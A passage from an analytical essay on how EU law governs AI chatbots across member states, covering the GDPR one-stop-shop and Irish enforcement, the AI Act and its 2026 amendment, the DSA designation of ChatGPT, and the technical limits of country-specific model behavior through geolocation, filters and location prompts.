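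Christakis and Monga imagine DeepSeek gaining a recognized EU establishment one month before one of these authorities fines it. If other courts followed the Rome judgment, they would annul that fine and any later one from an authority outside the new home state. A company that expects enforcement in several countries therefore has a strong incentive to set up in one of them before any authority reaches a decision. The establishment would need real activity, which costs money and gives a regulator something to enforce against, but a large AI company could afford that.

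Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, can still fine an American chatbot company that has no establishment in the EU. In July 2026 it fined the US operator of Character.AI 158,000 euros, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports. The Garante found problems with the company's privacy notice, protection of minors and age checks. It also found that the company was late in naming an EU representative, which the GDPR requires only from companies without an EU establishment.

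### Why Ireland?

Google, Meta, Apple, LinkedIn and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead authority under the GDPR. Critics think its leniency helps attract companies to Ireland. According to PPC Land, the privacy organization noyb claims that Ireland has "de facto not enforced" the GDPR against large American companies and has collected only 0.6% of the fines it announced. noyb also objected when Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former public policy director at WhatsApp, as one of its three data protection commissioners in 2025.

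The collection figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The DPC has issued 4.04 billion euros in fines since May 2018, but it can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, and companies appeal. Meta is still contesting a 1.2 billion euro fine in the Irish courts. Large fines face legal challenges in other countries too. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a 746 million euro fine against Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault.

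Ireland's conduct before a fine is more revealing. In the WhatsApp case, other authorities had to push for a tougher result. In December 2022, the board ordered the DPC to investigate further how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used especially sensitive data. The DPC challenged the order in the EU's General Court, arguing that the board had no power to issue it, and lost in January 2025. PPC Land traces the dispute to a complaint that noyb filed on May 25, 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The DPC may have sincerely believed that the board had overstepped, but the complaint was nearly seven years old when the court ruled.

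None of this proves that companies chose Dublin for a lenient regulator. Ireland also offers low corporate taxes, an English-speaking workforce and many experienced employees at neighboring firms. Google and Facebook had headquarters there before the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, so the one-stop-shop can't have drawn them. OpenAI arrived later, when the DPC's reputation was well known, but the timing doesn't show how much that reputation influenced its choice.

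ITPro read OpenAI's move as an effort to reduce regulatory friction. This is plausible, but reducing friction is a different motive from seeking leniency. A company facing investigations in several countries would benefit from having a single regulator, even a strict one, and OpenAI could also have gained one by establishing itself in Paris or Madrid. The dates don't show which motive it had, since OpenAI incorporated its subsidiary after the bug but before the Italian ban. As with the broadcasters that moved to London or Luxembourg, the reason for the move is much harder to determine than its effect.

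### What the Irish authority has done about AI

The DPC has been active on AI. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. During the pause, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training. Meta improved its notices and its procedure for objecting, and added technical measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output. Meta went ahead with the training in May 2025. The Irish intervention covered users in the whole European Economic Area, whereas Italy's ban on ChatGPT applied only in Italy.

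The DPC was tougher with X (formerly Twitter). In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that no lead authority had used such powers against an AI company before. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. But in the second quarter of 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of European users' data for AI training.

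A later inquiry directly concerns a model's outputs. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) began investigating X over sexualized images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with Grok. Data protection law applies because an image of an identifiable person is personal data. The lead authority can therefore investigate some outputs that a government might otherwise regulate through criminal law or rules on harmful content.

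The Data Protection Commission (DPC) does most of its work on AI less publicly. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launch. The process covered about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. On December 4, 2026, the DPC announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on private messages accessed through AI agents, but had now promised not to.

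That promise could protect millions of people sooner than a fine would. But the DPC did not name the companies, so a user in Rome can't easily tell whether the promise covers the chatbot on their phone. These agreements also give courts nothing to review and other companies no precedent to follow.

In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on procedure in cross-border GDPR cases, which will apply from April 2027. It generally gives authorities 15 months to finish an investigation, with up to 12 more in complex cases. Helen Dixon, who led the Irish authority for a decade, welcomed it as a partial correction at a conference in May 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* (2026) reports that she called the one-stop-shop "at best a partial success". The GDPR had left the details of procedure to national law, so authorities and companies argued over every step. In almost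 every big case they disputed the company's legal status, including where its main establishment was.

Deadlines may help with cases that drag on for years, but they don't change which authority leads. At the same conference, Herke Kranenborg, a member of the European Commission's Legal Service speaking for himself, supported the more radical solution of sending the biggest cross-border cases directly to the European level.

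## Which approach did the EU choose for AI?

The EU has already done for AI what Kranenborg proposed for data protection. The European Commission itself enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Those rules are in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 as a regulation, so the same text applies directly in every member state.

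The EU's AI Act combines two approaches. It applies a destination rule to companies outside the Union, which must follow the Act if they supply AI to Europeans. Inside the Union, a single set of rules largely replaces the choice between origin and destination, so a company in Dublin has the same obligations under the Act as one in Paris. But those obligations cover only a small part of what a chatbot might say, and the rest is left to other EU laws and national governments.

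### A destination rule for the outside world

Article 2 of the Act determines who has to comply. Its current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), can cover a company outside the EU in two main ways.

The company may place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. This applies regardless of where the company is established or whether customers pay. A free chatbot without advertisements is therefore covered, although its status under the e-Commerce Directive is slightly uncertain.

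The Act can also apply based on where a system's output is used, as with the Toronto consultancy that scores job applicants for a client in Lyon. Read literally, this could cover a company that never meant to deal with Europe but whose customer forwarded a result there. One of the Act's recitals narrows the rule to output intended for use in the Union. However, Article 2 itself has no such limit, and recitals guide interpretation but are not binding.

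The Act exempts some activities wherever the company is based. It does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, or those developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts systems released under free and open-source licenses, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or have to meet its transparency rules. A person in Lyon who runs an open-weight model for private purposes has no obligations as a deployer.

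Non-EU providers of general-purpose models and high-risk systems must appoint an authorized representative, a person or company in the Union with a written mandate to carry out the provider's duties under the Act. This gives regulators someone to contact, but it is a much weaker connection to the EU than an establishment. A Californian company could appoint a firm in Dublin without moving any employees there, and Ireland would not become its home state. The representative's location mainly affects which national authority the Commission keeps informed.

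An AI company from outside the EU is in a simpler position than a foreign broadcaster. A Russian channel with no European establishment or satellite link could face a different media law in each member state, while an AI company from China or the United States faces one AI Act. The same rules apply whether or not the company is established in Europe.

### How much national governments may add

The television directive lets each member state set stricter rules for its own broadcasters, but the AI Act generally does not let states do the same with AI companies. According to the recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorizes them to. Some governments were already exploring their own AI rules, and lawmakers wanted to keep these from dividing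 the European market.

The exception for rules more favorable to workers is one of the few that the Act explicitly permits. Another recital leaves room for national laws that fall outside the Act's scope or pursue a different public interest. It gives labor law and the protection of minors as examples, but only "insofar as they are not specific to AI systems".

That condition would make it hard for France to copy California's companion chatbot law. A duty to disclose that a chatbot is artificial would overlap with the Act's disclosure rule. The Act doesn't require break reminders every three hours, as California's law does, and France could argue that they protect children, but a law that requires them only from chatbots is specific to AI. The French criminal ban on letting minors see pornography is more likely to survive because it applies to everyone.

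After *WebGroup*, a general law cannot bind an online service from another member state unless the government issues an order to that particular service. A government that wants stricter rules for chatbots can write a law specifically for them, which may conflict with the AI Act, or rely on a general law, which it cannot apply to companies in Dublin without such an order because of the origin rule.

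The exact position of the first of these limits is uncertain because it depends heavily on how courts read the recitals. It is also unclear how courts would treat a law that covers chatbots along with other services, such as one restricting addictive design in games, social media and companion apps.

### A common rule on refusals

The AI Act barely regulates the content of a chatbot's answers. No article specifies whether a model may write erotica, insult a king or explain how to end a pregnancy. The Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and requires providers to disclose that people are dealing with an AI. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy, and those with the most capable models must also manage serious risks.

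The EU now has a fairly detailed common rule on sexual imagery. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. From December 2, the amended Act bans AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material.

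The ban covers a provider if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A general image generator does not break the ban merely because someone once got it to produce such a picture. The recitals list possible preventive measures, including cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and "refusal training", which teaches a model to decline certain requests. A provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

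This is fully a model behavior norm, and it is the same across the EU, though national law affects its exact scope. The ban on child abuse material does not apply where national law recognizes a defense, such as one for police who need the material in a criminal case.

The new ban concerns the people shown in images, video, audio or similar material. It does not settle Request A, in which a minor asks for sexual role-play, because the worry there is the reader's age. A written scene between invented adults would be outside the ban even if a 13-year-old had asked for it.

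### Who enforces the Act

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. Each authority checks whether products on sale in its country are lawful, so a Maltese app available in Spain can come under the Spanish authority as well as the Maltese one. The Commission has exclusive power over general-purpose models and exercises it through its AI Office.

A chatbot is difficult to fit into this division because it is a system built on a model. The 2026 amendment clarified who supervises it:

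| Product or user | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the model | AI Office, with some exceptions |
| An AI system that is, or is built into, a designated very large platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A companion app built on a model from an unrelated company | National authority |
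| A school or employer that uses another company's chatbot | National authority |

The exceptions in the second row cover AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, as well as certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities with specialist knowledge usually keep responsibility for these cases.

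If the Spanish authority has good reason to suspect that ChatGPT violates the Act, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. The Spanish authority has no vote on the outcome, so it has less influence than Spain's data protection authority has in the GDPR's one-stop-shop.

In exchange, companies lose most of the benefit of choosing a home regulator. Italy lost its power to fine OpenAI for ChatGPT's launch because of the company's Irish establishment, but moving the office from Dublin to Madrid would not change who supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act. This is a clear improvement over the television and data protection systems, under which governments argued for years about where a company was established.

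A weakness of central enforcement is that if the Commission is slow or cautious, no other authority can take over the cases reserved for it. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) were concerned that the AI Office's place inside the Commission could limit its independence, and that it might lack the resources for its job. The 2026 amendment promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations.

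### What the Commission can do now

The Act's rules take effect in stages. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) gives the original timetable, which the amendment changed considerably. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Obligations for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those obligations, and most transparency rules |
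| December 2, 2026 | The bans on non-consensual intimate material and child abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Obligations for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants |
| August 2, 2028 | Obligations for high-risk AI in products subject to EU safety laws |

Providers of general-purpose models had obligations under the Act for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission can now demand information from these companies, evaluate their models, order corrections and withdraw a model from the EU market, according to RANE's *EU Brussels to gain enforcement powers over most capable AI models* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

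The amendment gave the AI Office similar powers over the chatbots and other systems it supervises. AI Office officials can enter a company's premises in the Union, examine its records and require it to explain how a system works. To end an investigation, a company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. A company that ignores binding commitments risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The AI Office has to share its preliminary conclusions before it makes a formal finding against a company.

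When the AI Office makes a company's commitments binding, it must publish the company's name and the main content of the decision. This corrects one weakness of the Irish data protection authority's informal agreements, which did not name the companies.

Generated content must also carry marks that computers can detect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. By the end of July, more than 180 organizations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply. The amendment extended the deadline to December 2 for systems on the market before August 2.

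The Toronto consultancy will not have to meet the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Data protection and employment law still apply.

### The Digital Services Act's division of power

The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, is the other main European law that affects chatbots. It regulates intermediary services, including web hosts, social networks and search engines. Its basic approach to enforcement follows the origin principle, since the member state where a service has its main establishment supervises it. That state appoints an authority called a digital services coordinator. A company with no EU establishment must name a legal representative, and the state where the representative is located supervises the company.

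This gives non-EU providers more than the GDPR does, because appointing a representative under the GDPR does not give them a single lead authority. It also lets them choose their regulator easily.

Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face additional duties, which only the Commission can enforce. The Commission can also enforce the ordinary duties against them, and the home state can act on those duties only if the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement. The EU thus kept home-state supervision for thousands of smaller services but gave the Commission primary responsibility for the largest ones.

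For the largest services, the Commission leads enforcement of the Digital Services Act and the home state helps. Receiving states cannot enforce the Act on their own, but they can send information and complaints to the authorities that can.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service subject to the Digital Services Act's strictest rules, which now cover 28 services. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The figure had been 120.4 million in October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026).

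ChatGPT was hard to classify under the Act, which was written before it existed and has no category for chatbots. The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Verfassungsblog argued in February that a written answer based on web pages is such a format, so a service can qualify as a search engine without displaying a list of links. The Commission agreed in substance. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts partly by searching the web.

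The Commission will supervise ChatGPT in cooperation with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI provides the service from Ireland, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). OpenAI must comply with its additional duties under the DSA by January 2027. It must assess the spread of illegal content and the risks ChatGPT creates for minors, elections, public security, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being, and take measures to reduce those risks.

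OpenAI has to repeat this assessment every year and before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks (Slaughter and May, 2026). It could have to do this often for a chatbot, since a new model may change millions of answers at once. OpenAI must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

These duties influence what a model says but don't prescribe its answers. Suppose OpenAI found that ChatGPT was encouraging teenagers' eating disorders. It would have to reduce that risk, but it could choose between retraining the model, adding a filter, checking ages or referring users to a doctor. The Commission could then challenge that choice as inadequate. The resulting rule could shape answers in all 27 EU countries, even though no legislature had voted on it.

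### Is the conversation itself covered?

The 159.1 million people use ChatGPT's search function. Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, because the model answers from what it learned in training. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, doubt that the designation clearly covers these conversations. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages.

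They also suggest a way around the problem. The Digital Services Act requires a company to assess risks from the designated service "and its related systems". The same model writes answers with and without a web search, so the chat function could count as a related system. Even if it does not, the Commission would probably have to look at the model's training and design to understand how it chooses and summarizes sources.

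That argument seems strong for problems that arise in both functions, such as a tendency to give dangerous medical advice. It is weaker for problems that occur only in long private conversations. A user who becomes emotionally dependent on ChatGPT over several months may never have used it to search the web. If the designation does not cover such conversations, the EU's strictest rules apply to ChatGPT's web searches but perhaps not to its conversations with a suicidal teenager.

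The answer matters less under the AI Act. OpenAI developed both ChatGPT and its model, so the AI Office would supervise the whole chatbot even without the designation. But the Act has no general duty to assess a chatbot's effect on users' mental health, so this supervision would not replace the designation in that respect.

The amendment is meant to prevent separate investigations of the same risk under the two laws. If an AI system is a designated search engine or part of one, regulators should start with the risk assessment and audits that the Digital Services Act requires. The AI Office can still investigate violations of the AI Act afterwards. The Commission can use information it collects under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which is odd because the Commission enforces both.

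### Illegal content is still mostly national

The Digital Services Act regulates how services deal with illegal content but mostly does not define it. Content is illegal if it breaks EU law or a member state's law that complies with EU law. Germany generally prohibits the public display of Nazi symbols, and Poland punishes insults to religious feelings. Many other member states have no such rules. A chatbot's picture or joke can therefore be lawful for a user in one country and unlawful once the user publishes it in another.

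The Commission cannot remove these differences by supervising ChatGPT more closely. When OpenAI assesses the risk of spreading illegal content, it must consider the criminal and civil law of 27 member states as well as EU law. The Digital Services Act does not require it to apply the strictest of these laws everywhere. A national authority's removal order should cover no more territory than its purpose requires, so a German order to remove a symbol should not normally affect what users in Denmark can see.

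The usual procedure for removing illegal content also works poorly for chatbots. On a social network, someone uploads a post, another person reports it, and the company takes it down. A chatbot writes its answer for one person, who may be the only one to see it, and deleting the answer does not stop the model from producing something similar. A government is more likely to want the model to behave differently, and for that it must again rely on national law and meet the conditions for enforcing that law against a foreign provider.

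EU law limits what a state can make illegal. Hungary's restrictions on content about same-sex relationships violate EU law, so an answer to Request B, the question on that subject, does not meet the Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content if it breaks only those restrictions. OpenAI would have no duty to treat it as a risk. A government may have a better chance of defending its laws on subjects such as blasphemy or insults to heads of state, and differences between national laws will remain there.

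### Does the Digital Services Act displace national child-protection rules?

Several governments want stricter age limits or age checks than the EU requires. The Digital Services Act partly determines whether they may impose them on online services.

A platform that wants to resist a national age check has a good textual argument. The Act is a regulation meant to fully harmonize the rules for intermediary services, and under its recitals, member states should not add requirements on matters it covers. Those matters include child safety. The Act requires online platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to keep them safe, and very large services must also reduce risks to minors. If each member state could decide which kind of age check counts as "appropriate", platforms would again face 27 sets of rules.

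Governments can reply that the same recitals permit national laws with other legitimate aims, that the Act never set a common age for seeing pornography or opening an account, and that criminal law and family policy remain largely national. The argument about aims is not very convincing when the national rule is designed to keep children safe online, since that is one of the Act's own purposes. The argument about ages is better, because a national law that sets the age at 15 or 18 may fill a gap that the Act left, even if the Commission decides how a very large platform must apply it.

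For chatbots, the outcome could depend on the type of service. The Digital Services Act's duty to protect minors applies to online platforms, which store users' content and distribute it to the public. A companion app that only holds private conversations does neither, so it may have no child-protection duty under that Act. It is then hard to see which EU rule would displace a national one. A national government would still have to respect the AI Act's limits on national AI rules and the origin rule for providers in other member states.

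ChatGPT is different because it is designated as a very large search engine. Search engines are not online platforms under the Act either, but very large ones must reduce risks to minors, and only the Commission can enforce that duty. Suppose Spain ordered OpenAI to check the age of everyone who asks ChatGPT for sexual role-play. If the Commission had already accepted a system that estimates age from a user's behavior, Spain would in effect be overruling the Commission. OpenAI could argue that the order intrudes on the Commission's exclusive powers.

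Spain's best answer might be that the designation's scope is in doubt. Sexual role-play does not normally need a web search, so if the designation does not cover the chat function, the Commission has no exclusive duty to enforce there and Spain has more room to act. OpenAI would then have an incentive to argue that the EU's strictest rules cover more of ChatGPT than critics think, because it may prefer a single regulator in Brussels to separate orders from Madrid, Paris and Warsaw.

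## Can a model be made to behave differently in each country?

Geofenced behavior is model behavior that changes with the country the user appears to be in. A Spanish order to check the ages of users in Spain, for example, assumes that a company can tell which users are there and make its model treat them differently. These two tasks need different technology, and a company can succeed at one and fail at the other.

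### Finding the user

Every device that contacts a chatbot sends a network address so that the reply can reach it. Several companies sell databases that match ranges of these addresses to places. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues tested four of these databases in *Lost in the Prefix* (2026), using 37,302 observations with known locations in 175 countries. Each database put fewer than 1% of them in the wrong country.

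The databases were much worse at finding locations within a country. The median error was 3 to 16 kilometers on fixed connections but 179 to 207 kilometers on mobile networks, where one block of addresses often covers a large area. These errors hardly matter for a French or Spanish rule, but they matter more for California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which applies only within the state.

Wrong-country errors also tend to cluster. Two databases each placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. In Europe, the mistakes were mostly between neighbors such as Germany and France. A company could therefore locate users very accurately on average but still apply the wrong rules to many satellite users in one small country. Real traffic is harder to locate than this sample, because Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place. Many of those probably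 belonged to shared connections or to virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else.

Marques and Gasser (2026), in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, used the speed of light to test the same four providers' country estimates. A signal in optical fiber travels about 204 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply comes back within two milliseconds, the address can be at most 204 kilometers away. On June 30, 2026, the estimates were physically possible for 93.6% to 98.7% of IPv4 addresses (the older format) but only 80.7% to 89.0% of IPv6 addresses (the newer one). Both researchers work for IPinfo, which scored highest on both formats. Many of the addresses belonged to network equipment, so the figures are not error rates for chatbot users. An estimate can also pass this test and still be wrong, because a slow reply is compatible with many countries.

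A company can also locate customers by their billing address. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) did this in *State of AI*, a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. They considered network location too imprecise, and often anonymized. A billing address stays the same when a customer crosses a border, which suits some rules but not others. Free users don't have one, however, and a multinational company may pay for staff in several countries from one account.

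The simplest method is to ask users where they are. They can explain circumstances that no technical signal reveals, such as living in one country and working in another, but they can also give false answers. Device location, which phones calculate from satellite signals and nearby networks, is far more precise, but users normally have to allow it. Many people would object to sharing their exact position just to ask a chatbot about religion.

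| Signal | What it indicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection appears to join the internet | Shared, satellite and VPN connections |
| Billing country | Where the customer pays | Free users, and companies with staff in several countries |
| Account declaration | Where the user claims to be or to live | False answers |
| Device location | Where the device is | Needs permission and reveals exact movements |
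| Language | Which language the user prefers for this question | Weak evidence of location |

Some users will always get around a location check. In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether this leaves a geoblock with no legal value. The case concerned a scholarly edition of Anne Frank's diary that Belgian non-profit organizations had published online. According to Mondaq's *Anne Frank Fonds case AG opinion on copyright territoriality and borderless technology*, copyright expired in most EU countries in 2016 but lasts until 2037 in the Netherlands. The publishers blocked Dutch visitors and asked users to declare where they were.

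The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026) explains that the website in the case had to use an "effective" technological measure to keep out visitors from countries where the work is protected. According to CMS's *Geo-Blocking, VPNs and Territorial Reach* and Wolters Kluwer's *State-of-the-art geo-blocking is good enough even if VPNs enable circumvention*, the block must also be state of the art, but the possibility of bypassing it with a VPN does not by itself make it ineffective.

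The case was about copyright, and a regulator could demand more of a chatbot that exposes children to sexual content. But if a law tolerated no evasion, a company's only safe choice would be to apply the restriction worldwide.

### What small errors add up to

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 1 million of them in country A, which restricts a subject. The company's system for locating users misses 2% of those in country A and wrongly places 0.1% of everyone else there. These error rates are invented but plausible for a good system.

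| | In country A | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000,000 | 99,000,000 |
| Restricted | 980,000 | 99,000 |
| Unrestricted | 20,000 | 98,901,000 |

The system treats 99.88% of users correctly, but it restricts 99,000 people who are outside country A and fails to restrict 20,000 who are inside it. Most of the errors affect people outside the country because there are 99 times as many of them, even though their error rate is only a twentieth as high. About one in eleven restricted users is outside country A.

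The same error rates are a bigger problem for small countries. If country A had only 100,000 of the 100 million users, its rule would restrict 98,000 people inside the country and 99,900 outside it, so just over half of the people restricted would be in other countries.

Adding a second signal lets the company choose which kind of error to reduce. Suppose it also checks the billing country, which has the same error rates, and the two signals fail independently. If the company restricts only users whom both signals place in country A, it wrongly restricts about 99 outsiders but misses 39,600 residents. If it restricts everyone whom either signal places there, it misses only 400 residents but restricts about 198,000 outsiders. Real signals are not fully independent. For example, both will give the wrong country for an employee who uses a foreign company's network and account.

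The better choice depends on the rule. With Request A, in which a minor asks for sexual role-play, a company might accept many unnecessary age checks to avoid failing to identify minors. With Request B, the question about same-sex relationships, restricting the wrong person withholds lawful information, so even a company that had decided to comply would have good reason to require both signals. In either case, fewer people are harmed than are placed under the wrong rule, because most of them will never ask about the subject.

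### Language as a stand-in for location

The prompt's language is the only signal of the user's country that a model always has. Wang and Suresh found that the seven models they tested used this signal, and that language mattered more than where the developer was based.

When instructed to give a single answer, models from Chinese developers used US rules for 81.1% of prompts in English, compared with 69.6% for models from American developers. With no added instructions, the American models used China's rules for 42.9% of prompts in Chinese and US rules for 29.2% of prompts in English.

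The prompts were phrases such as "Legal protections against discrimination", with less context than real users usually give. One person classified all 2,520 responses. A second person independently reclassified 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83.3%, so the labeling was reasonably reliable, though not exact.

Suppose a woman who has lost her job in Madrid asks Request C, the question about unemployment benefits, in English. If the model answers for only one country, she will probably get American rules. If she asks in Chinese, she may well get China's. Even asking in Spanish may not get her Spain's rules. *Location Not Found* gives the example of a model that answered 911 when asked in Spanish for the emergency number. That is correct in Mexico, but Spain's number is 112.

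The same study asked 32 models questions like this in 11 languages other than English. The American answer appeared in 50% of the responses, although it matched the correct local answer only 26% of the time. When the researchers removed the ambiguity by naming the country, the more accurate models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors were American answers.

English is a particularly poor indicator of a user's location. Aubakirova and colleagues report that English accounted for 82.87% of the text OpenRouter processed, even though more than half of the usage came from outside the United States. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so English's share is probably lower among ordinary users.

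For Request C, a network address in Madrid is a much better guide to the relevant country than the language is. It can still point to the wrong country, because the woman might be asking for her brother in Dublin. The model could start from Spanish rules and name Spain in its first sentence, so that she notices if that is a mistake.

### Five ways to change the answer

Once the company has settled on a country, it can block the user's access to the model, check messages to and from the model, give the model different instructions, adjust the model itself, or use a different model.

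| Method | Cost | Precision | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking access | Low | Poor, because lawful uses disappear too | Easy |
| Filters on input and output | Moderate | Depends on the rules and the filter | Fairly easy if outsiders can read the policy |
| Location instructions | Low | Unreliable, with effects on unrelated answers | The instructions are easy to read, but their effects are hard to predict |
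| Fine-tuned variants | High, and recurring with each new model | Potentially good in tested situations | Hard |
| Separate models | Usually highest | Varies widely | Hardest, because the models may differ in every respect |

Blocking a service in one country is simple. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy within days of the Italian regulator's order in 2023. But the block also kept Italians from using it for harmless tasks, such as getting help with a spreadsheet. A company can instead block a single function, as X did with some of Grok's image features, which does less damage if the function is easy to separate from the rest. Companies can't block questions about religion this way, because answering them isn't a separate function.

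### Filters

A filter is usually a second, smaller model that checks the user's message, the main model's answer, or both. An input filter can reject a question before the main model uses any compute to answer it. An output filter checks the answer itself, so it can allow a harmless answer to a sensitive question.

Newer filters can read a written policy each time they run, so a company could give the same filter the French rules for one user and the Polish rules for the next. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies of about 20 rules each. The model had to list exactly which rules a conversation broke.

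GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models and filters, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or applied only under certain conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. Statutes contain many exceptions and conditions. For example, a ban on showing minors sexual content may exempt health education, and a filter that overlooks the exemption will block a biology lesson.

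These scores understate how well the filters would work in use. A company mostly needs to know whether to block a message, and a filter that finds two of three broken rules will still block it. *AdaGuard* (2026) scored models on this simpler decision using F1, which combines the share of violations a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On policies supplied at run time, its small filter scored 88.2 out of 100, against 88.8 for a model more than six times its size. Size matters because the company has to run the filter on every message without noticeably slowing the conversation.

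A company can also train a filter for one place. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) adapted an existing filter to Taiwan using 16,267 example prompts and a single workstation. The filter's F1 score rose by 0.289 on a scale from 0 to 1. It wrongly flagged about 0.2% of harmless prompts, compared with about 3.9% for the strongest competing filter. The computing was cheap, but the labor probably cost more, since at least two people had to judge each of nearly 3,000 difficult prompts. Someone would have to repeat that work in every country and update it as slang and politics change.

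Chu and colleagues point out that Taiwan and Singapore might want different labels for prompts about same-sex marriage, although people in both places write in Mandarin. This is the same problem as in Request B. A filter for "Chinese" would have to apply one of the two governments' views. In addition, TWGuard checks only the prompt, so it can't distinguish a neutral answer about the law from one that breaks it.

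### Telling the model where the user is

The easiest way to localize answers is to state the user's country in the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model. If the prompt states that the user is in Kenya, the model can give Kenyan emergency numbers without asking for a location. The difficulty is that the prompt includes this information in all other conversations too.

Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, measured the side effects on five models. They paired 100 requests unrelated to geography, such as writing a metaphor about time, with each of 193 countries. They stated the country in a short user profile placed before the request, in the system prompt, or in both, and counted how many answers mentioned the country.

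In the worst case, Llama 3.1-8B with both methods, the rate rose from 0.04% (8 of 19,300 answers) to 31.7% (6,121 answers). Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better with the system prompt alone, at 3.8%, but its rate reached 16.0% with the user profile. One model, told that its user was in Kiribati, described time as "a tide in Kiribati".

Even the word "Unknown" in place of a country had an effect. It raised Llama's rate to between 12 and 72 times the baseline, and some answers treated Unknown as a real place with its own locals and kingdom. A company that can't locate a user should therefore probably leave out the location line. Col and Chan also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning two of the models, Llama and Qwen3-8B, but this made almost no difference to Llama and made Qwen3-8B worse.

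Part of the effect may come from the system prompt, which also told the model to "avoid being generic" and could have encouraged it to add local details. On the other hand, the researchers counted only explicit place names, so they would have missed subtler changes in tone or assumptions.

A metaphor about Kiribati is harmless, but naming a country with strict speech laws could have a more worrying effect: making a model cautious about subjects those laws don't cover. The experiment did not test for this. A company could reduce both risks by giving the model the location only when the question depends on it, but another model would then have to decide which questions do.

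### Do models know the local rules?

A location instruction works only if the model knows what local law or custom requires. Yin, Qiu and colleagues' *SafeWorld* (2024), an early test of this knowledge, asked models 2,342 questions about norms and laws in 50 countries, and the models of the time did poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned a small model on pairs of good and bad answers. Some of the bad answers cited the right rule but were inappropriate, and others were appropriate but cited the wrong rule. This model beat GPT-4o, then one of the strongest available, on all three of the study's measures.

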